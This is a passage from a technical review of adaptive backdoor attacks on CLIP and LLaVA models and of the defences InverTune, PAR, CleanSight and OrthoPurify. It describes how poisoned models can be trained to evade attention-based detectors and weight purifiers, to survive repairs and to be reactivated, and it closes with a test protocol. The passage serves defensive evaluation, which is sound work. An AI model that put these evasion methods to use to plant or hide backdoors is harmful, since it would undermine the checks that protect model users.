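The attacker's choice of target also matters. Sun and colleagues varied the target on ResNet-50, then varied the image encoder, and measured BadCLIP's attack success rate after four repairs.

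| Model and target | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | PAR | InverTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, "ski" | 77.75% | 16.16% | 11.72% | 1.51% |
| ResNet-50, "banana" | 74.85% | 20.41% | 17.65% | 1.14% |
| ResNet-50, "lemon" | 72.82% | 25.36% | 36.07% | 1.01% |
| ResNet-101 | 42.53% | 3.25% | 1.17% | 1.00% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.33% | 31.17% | 18.14% | 0.09% |
| ViT-B/32 | 79.36% | 64.60% | 76.37% | 0.17% |

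After PAR, the attack works on about 22% of images, averaged over the three targets. This average understates the risk from an attacker who knows that the defender will use PAR and doesn't mind which target they get, because they can try all three in private and release the "lemon" version, which works on 36% of images.

#### Training against InverTune

InverTune has been tested against attackers who knew both the defence and the model. Sun and colleagues designed two versions of BadCLIP to resist InverTune's trigger reconstruction. One balanced this resistance against the strength of the backdoor. The other optimised the trigger only for resistance and relied on the poisoned fine-tuning to make the trigger work.

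Before the defence, the two versions succeeded on 98.58% and 99.34% of images. InverTune inferred the right target both times, and its reconstructed triggers worked on 95.77% and 63.51% of images. After the repair, the two versions succeeded on only 0.13% and 0.01% of images.

These rates are lower than the 0.49% to 1.51% that ordinary BadCLIP achieved against InverTune on the same architecture. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse is not the strongest one. The balanced version hardly hindered the reconstruction, which suggests that its resistance was too weak to test the defence properly.

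Both versions also left InverTune's target inference intact, although the repair depends on that step. In tests by Wang and colleagues, BadVision defeated the target inference even though it was not designed to evade InverTune. An attack designed to defeat that step would be a more demanding test.

### Triggers trained to survive transformations

The spatial transformation that Zhang and colleagues tested on LLaVA comes from *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li and colleagues, 2020). An attacker who expects a defence to mirror, shrink and rotate images can vary the trigger in the same ways during the poisoned training, so that the model learns the altered versions too.

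The LLaVA tests did not include an attacker who knew the defence. Zhang and colleagues always placed the BadNet patch in the upper-left corner, so mirroring moved it to a corner where it had never appeared during training. Shrinking and rotation changed it further. The attack's success rate was only 31.25% for COCO captions, but it would probably have been higher if the attacker had trained the model with patches in many positions, sizes and orientations.

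Choosing the rotation at random does not solve this problem. The attacker doesn't need to know which angle the defender will use, because they can train the backdoor to work across the whole range. However, a model that responds to many versions of a trigger might also respond to more clean pictures, and the defender could notice the target output appearing on them.

Reconstruction methods need a similar test. An attacker can learn from the published method that ZIP tends to keep the coarse part of a trigger, and choose a coarse trigger for that reason. ZIP's success against WaNet on LLaVA doesn't show how it would perform against such an attacker.

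### Hiding from CleanSight

Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of backdoor to evade CleanSight on LLaVA-1.5 7B, using questions from VQAv2. The first kept the ratio of attention on the picture to attention on the prompt close to its normal value. The second also kept CleanSight's detection score within the normal range. The third spread attention evenly over the picture so that no token would stand out.

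Each cell gives the ASR before and after CleanSight, then the share of triggered inputs that it detected.

| What the training tried to hide | BadNet | Blended | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention ratio | 100% → 0%; 100% | 99.6% → 0%; 100% | 98.4% → 7.4%; 93% |
| Detection score | 88.4% → 0%; 95% | 98.8% → 0%; 100% | 52.7% → 4.2%; 92% |
| Peaks in attention | 89.4% → 0%; 100% | 97.6% → 0%; 100% | 100% → 0%; 100% |

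Missed detections account for both of the ASRs above zero. If suppression always works on flagged inputs, and the attack succeeds at its usual rate on the others, then

$$\text{ASR after}=(1-\text{detection rate})\times\text{ASR before}$$

For the ISSBA model with the hidden attention ratio, this gives 0.07 × 98.4% ≈ 6.9%, close to the measured 7.4%. For the one with the hidden detection score, it gives 0.08 × 52.7% ≈ 4.2%, which matches the measurement. For BadNet in the second row, the formula predicts 4.4%, but the measured figure was 0%. The backdoor apparently didn't activate on the inputs that CleanSight missed there, which may be why their attention looked normal.

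At a 7.4% success rate, an attacker who submits ten pictures has a 54% chance of at least one success if each attempt is independent (1 − 0.926<sup>10</sup>).

#### Why even attention did not help the attacker

Zhang and colleagues argue that the model must still attend to the trigger at some point, and that CleanSight can use this remaining signal. A simpler explanation is CleanSight's suppression cutoff. At the default cutoff of 0.0001, if even one head spreads more than 5.76% of its attention evenly over the picture, CleanSight hides the whole picture, including the trigger.

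With a cutoff of 0.001, CleanSight would hide nothing unless that head gave more than 57.6% of its attention to the picture. The higher cutoff preserves more of the picture and worked well against ordinary attacks, but it might fail against this one. A defender who raises the cutoff would need to repeat the adaptive test.

The test also bears on whether a backdoor needs concentrated attention. Without a defence, the models trained to spread their attention evenly still gave the target output on 89% to 100% of triggered images. Either the training did not make the attention much more even, or a backdoor can work without strong peaks in attention. Measuring how evenly these models spread their attention would show which explanation is right.

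#### What the three tests leave out

The nine adaptive tests cover only BadNet, Blended and ISSBA. When Yang and colleagues ran CleanSight against TrojVLM with no attempt at evasion, the ASR was 11.7%. That is higher than in any of the adaptive tests, so 7.4% is not a worst case for CleanSight.

The attackers also tried to evade detection and suppression separately. A stronger test would train a single backdoor to evade both, using several penalty strengths, since a weak penalty may leave the attention almost unchanged and a strong one may destroy the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot fully hide the shift in attention without destroying the backdoor. The ISSBA model trained to hide its attention ratio is at least a partial counterexample, because its attack still worked on 98.4% of images when no defence was used, and about 7% of triggered inputs escaped detection.

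### Hiding from OrthoPurify

OrthoPurify compares the suspect adapter's weight change with that of a short clean training run and removes leading directions that differ by more than 50°. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who penalises any part of the weight change that lies outside the clean run's directions. A stronger penalty makes the backdoored update resemble ordinary learning more closely. The test used the BadNet trigger on LLaVA captions and three angle thresholds for OrthoPurify.

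| Penalty strength | ASR, no defence | ASR, 50° | ASR, 30° | ASR, 20° | CIDEr, no defence | CIDEr, 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 112.7 | 112.2 |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 0% | 122.4 | 116.2 |
| 0.2 | 97.7% | 96.1% | 15.6% | 0% | 117.9 | 123.3 |
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 95.3% | 25.0% | 0% | 122.0 | 120.3 |
| 0.27 | 93.8% | 91.4% | 10.9% | 0% | 123.3 | 117.1 |
| 0.28 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 122.8 | 116.2 |

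At the default threshold of 50°, the defence failed almost completely. Even with the weakest penalty, the ASR was still 95.3% after the repair. CIDEr stayed between 119 and 123 at that threshold wherever the hidden backdoor survived, so a defender would have had no warning.

Yang and colleagues then lowered the defender's threshold to 20°, which brought the ASR to 0% at every penalty strength. They conclude that the attacker faces an unavoidable trade-off, because a penalty of 0.28 or more destroys the backdoor by itself. At penalties up to 0.27, however, the attacker lost very little, since the undefended ASR was at least 93.8% and clean captions scored higher than without the penalty.

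The defence succeeded at a threshold of 20°, but the defender chose that threshold after the attacker had trained. An attacker who knew it in advance could have trained specifically to keep the angles below 20°. Testing several penalty strengths against this threshold is still informative, because the attacker's penalty doesn't depend on it.

A defender doesn't know whether the attacker has adapted, so they would have to use 20° every time. Most of the directions shared by backdoored and clean training differed by less than 30°, so a 20° threshold can also remove ordinary learning. In one adaptive test, with a penalty of 0.26, CIDEr fell from 125.4 to 116.9. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on benign models only at 50°, so the usual loss of performance at 20° is unknown.

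The sample also appears to be smaller than in the main tests. The ASRs in the table all match multiples of 1/128, allowing for rounding, which suggests 128 test images. If so, zero successes are compatible with a true ASR of up to 2.3% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.6% for a test on 512 images.

#### Spreading the backdoor over more directions

OrthoPurify inspects only the ten leading directions of each weight matrix, so an attacker might try to move the backdoor into other directions. Yang and colleagues tested this by penalising the ten largest singular values during poisoned training. The strongest penalty cut the largest singular value in the adapter's second layer from 3.94 to 1.46, and without the defence, the attack still worked on 99.8% of images.

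After OrthoPurify, the ASR was 0% at four of the five penalty strengths and 7.6% at the other. The backdoor had mostly stayed within the leading directions. OrthoPurify flagged 7 of these directions without the penalty and as many as 17 with it, probably out of 20, since LLaVA's adapter has two weight matrices.

Removing so many directions did more damage. The repair raised CIDEr by about three points without the penalty, but lowered it from 131.34 to 118.52 with the strongest penalty. The attacker lost the backdoor but made the repair considerably more damaging, so Yang and colleagues are too generous to the defence when they say the strategy did not succeed.

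The one surviving backdoor appeared at a penalty of 0.1. The nearest strengths tested were 0.01 and 0.5, so a finer search might find a backdoor that survives more often. It would also be worth testing the two penalties together, because an attacker could use the alignment penalty to disguise the leading directions while moving the rest of the backdoor elsewhere.

Two other changes to the attack also failed against OrthoPurify. Yang and colleagues trained one backdoor with three different target phrases, which together appeared on 99.8% of triggered images, and OrthoPurify reduced this to 0%. They also trained a backdoor on a noisy copy of the public adapter and transferred the weight change to the real one. This backdoor worked on every image before the repair and on none afterwards. The test represents an attacker who lacks the exact public weights, and most defenders should expect a stronger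 attacker than that.

### Restoring a backdoor with new poisoned data

A repaired model may later be trained further, and an attacker with access to the new data can poison the model again. Singh and colleagues tested PAR against this attack, using the striped overlay.

| Stage | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 58.6% | 98.6% |
| After PAR | 53.5% | 0.1% |
| After re-poisoning | 53.7% | 98.0% |
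| After a second PAR repair | 48.2% | 0.1% |

The experiment tested whether a second repair with PAR would bring back the old backdoor. PAR moves the re-poisoned model away from its starting point, and the original poisoned model would be an acceptable end point because it is far from that start and performs well on clean data. The second repair did not bring back the old backdoor.

Singh and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, but it is a weak one because the attacker used ordinary poisoning both times and never trained the backdoor to survive PAR. The striped overlay is also one of the triggers that PAR removes most reliably. Repeating the test with the striped patch or BadCLIP would be more informative. Each repair lowered accuracy by about five points, and the two together lowered it by more than ten.

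Yang and colleagues measured how much new poisoned data an attacker would need to restore the backdoor. They trained repaired LLaVA models on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples, using the BadNet and TrojVLM attacks. The undefended model and those treated with Fine-Pruning or CLP returned to a high attack success rate (ASR) with as few as 50 samples. The ASR of the model treated with OrthoPurify rose much more slowly.

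They interpret this as evidence that pruning hides a backdoor, while OrthoPurify removes the backdoor's basis in the weights. The comparison with CLP is uneven because CLP's ASR was still above 50% on both attacks before any re-poisoning. Fine-Pruning is the better comparison because it had almost eliminated both attacks by then.

The comparison also lacks a benign model that never contained the backdoor. An attacker who can train a model can poison a clean one, so no repair can be expected to prevent re-poisoning altogether. A repair has done as well as it could if re-poisoning the repaired model takes about as much poisoned data as poisoning a benign one. If it takes less, some of the old backdoor probably remains.

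### Reactivating a backdoor without training

An attacker may be able to reactivate a backdoor after a repair by changing only the image. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, argue that many repairs leave the backdoor dormant, so the original trigger no longer works but a slightly altered version does. Yang and colleagues also call their test with 10 to 500 samples "reactivation", but unlike this attack, it changes the model's weights.

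Re-poisoning requires access to the training data, which a defender can restrict, but any user of a public service can attempt reactivation because it only requires submitting an image.

To look for dormant backdoors, Zhu and colleagues compare a repaired model with the poisoned model and a clean one. They find the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the poisoned model, then measure how similar the three models' activations are on triggered images. For layer *l*, write *S*<sub>D,A</sub> for the similarity between the defended and attacked models, and *S*<sub>C,A</sub> for that between the clean and attacked models. The backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) averages a rescaled similarity over *N* layers:

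$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{S_{A,A}^{(l)}-S_{C,A}^{(l)}}$$

The poisoned model scores 1 and the clean model scores 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one layer the repaired model's similarity to the poisoned model is 0.82 and the clean model's is 0.30. The poisoned model's similarity to itself is 1, so the repaired model's score for that layer is (0.82 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.74. By this measure, the repaired model is much closer to the poisoned model than to the clean one.

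Zhu and colleagues found the BEC stayed high across several attacks and repairs even when the ASR was close to zero. Similar activations don't prove that a backdoor can still work, so they also searched for small changes to the original trigger that would restore the target output. They considered attackers who can read the repaired weights, those who can only query the model and see its scores, and those who must practise on models they have repaired themselves. They report success against image classifiers and against CLIP models poisoned as in the CleanCLIP experiments.

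Such a test needs a clean model as a control, because a single perturbation can make even a clean model misclassify many images. A search that finds a working pattern has therefore not necessarily found an old backdoor. If the same search, with the same limits, succeeds more often on the repaired model than on a clean one, the difference is evidence of a dormant backdoor. That difference can be large, as it was for InverTune's reconstructed triggers, which almost never worked on a clean CLIP model.

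#### Applying the test to newer repairs

The newer repairs have been only partially tested in this way. Sun and colleagues showed that adversarial patterns computed on a BadCLIP model stopped working after InverTune repaired it, but those patterns were designed for the weights before the repair. A reactivation test would start from the real trigger and search again for adversarial patterns on the repaired model.

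There is some reason to test OrthoPurify against such an attacker, because it may not remove the backdoor completely. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the weight change remained along the directions that carried the backdoor. OrthoPurify left at most 17% of that change's squared size, while the other repairs left at least 93%. In unsquared terms, 17% is about 41% of the original size (√0.17). The standard triggers no longer work at that level, but a stronger or slightly altered trigger might. A simple check would be to raise the Blended trigger's opacity at inference from 10% to 20% or 30%, then run a full search if the attack success rate begins to rise.

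CleanSight does not change the weights, so the backdoor remains intact and an attacker does not need to reactivate it. An altered trigger would only have to get past the detector. In the published evasion tests, the attacker changes the training but uses the standard trigger, so the tests don't cover an attacker who adjusts the image after CleanSight is in place.

### A test protocol

A sound adaptive test could follow these steps:

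1. **Fix the defence first.** Record every threshold, the clean data and the number of training steps before running any attack. If the defender changes a setting in response to an attack, the attacker should get another turn.
2. **State the attacker's access.** Say whether they know the weights, the method, its settings and the clean samples, and whether they control the data, the training or only the images.
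3. **Vary the triggers and targets.** Include patches with different textures, whole-picture patterns, warping and a trigger optimised on the model. For generative models, include target phrases that replace the answer and phrases inserted into it.
4. **Attack the full defence.** If it has a detector and a purifier, train a backdoor against both together. If it has a random step, judge the attack by its average success over many draws.
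5. **Check the attack itself.** It should have a high ASR without the defence, and it should do at least as well against the defence as the ordinary attack.
6. **Try to restore the backdoor.** Test re-poisoning and reactivation separately, and apply the same amount of effort to a benign model.
7. **Report the worst result.** Give the highest ASR alongside the clean performance at the same settings.

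The settings chosen in step 1 can determine the outcome. OrthoPurify's worst ASR in the alignment test is 96.1% with the threshold fixed at 50° and 0% with it fixed at 20°. But a defender who fixes it at 20° has to accept any side effects of that threshold on every model, including clean ones.

The check in step 5 would have flagged the adaptive tests of InverTune, where knowing the defence made the attacks less successful. A result like that usually means the attack needs more work. It is also a reason to have a different team run the attacks, since in all the adaptive tests of PAR, InverTune, CleanSight and OrthoPurify described here, the people who designed the defence also designed the attack. The outside team needs a stated budget of computing time and queries, because an attack that fails after ten attempts might succeed after a thousand.

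Taking the highest ASR from many attacks biases the estimate slightly upward. Suppose 30 attacks each have a true ASR of 1%, and a tester measures each on 512 images. The highest of the 30 results will typically be around 2% by chance alone. The tester should therefore rerun the attack with the highest result on new images and report the new result, along with the number of attacks they tried.
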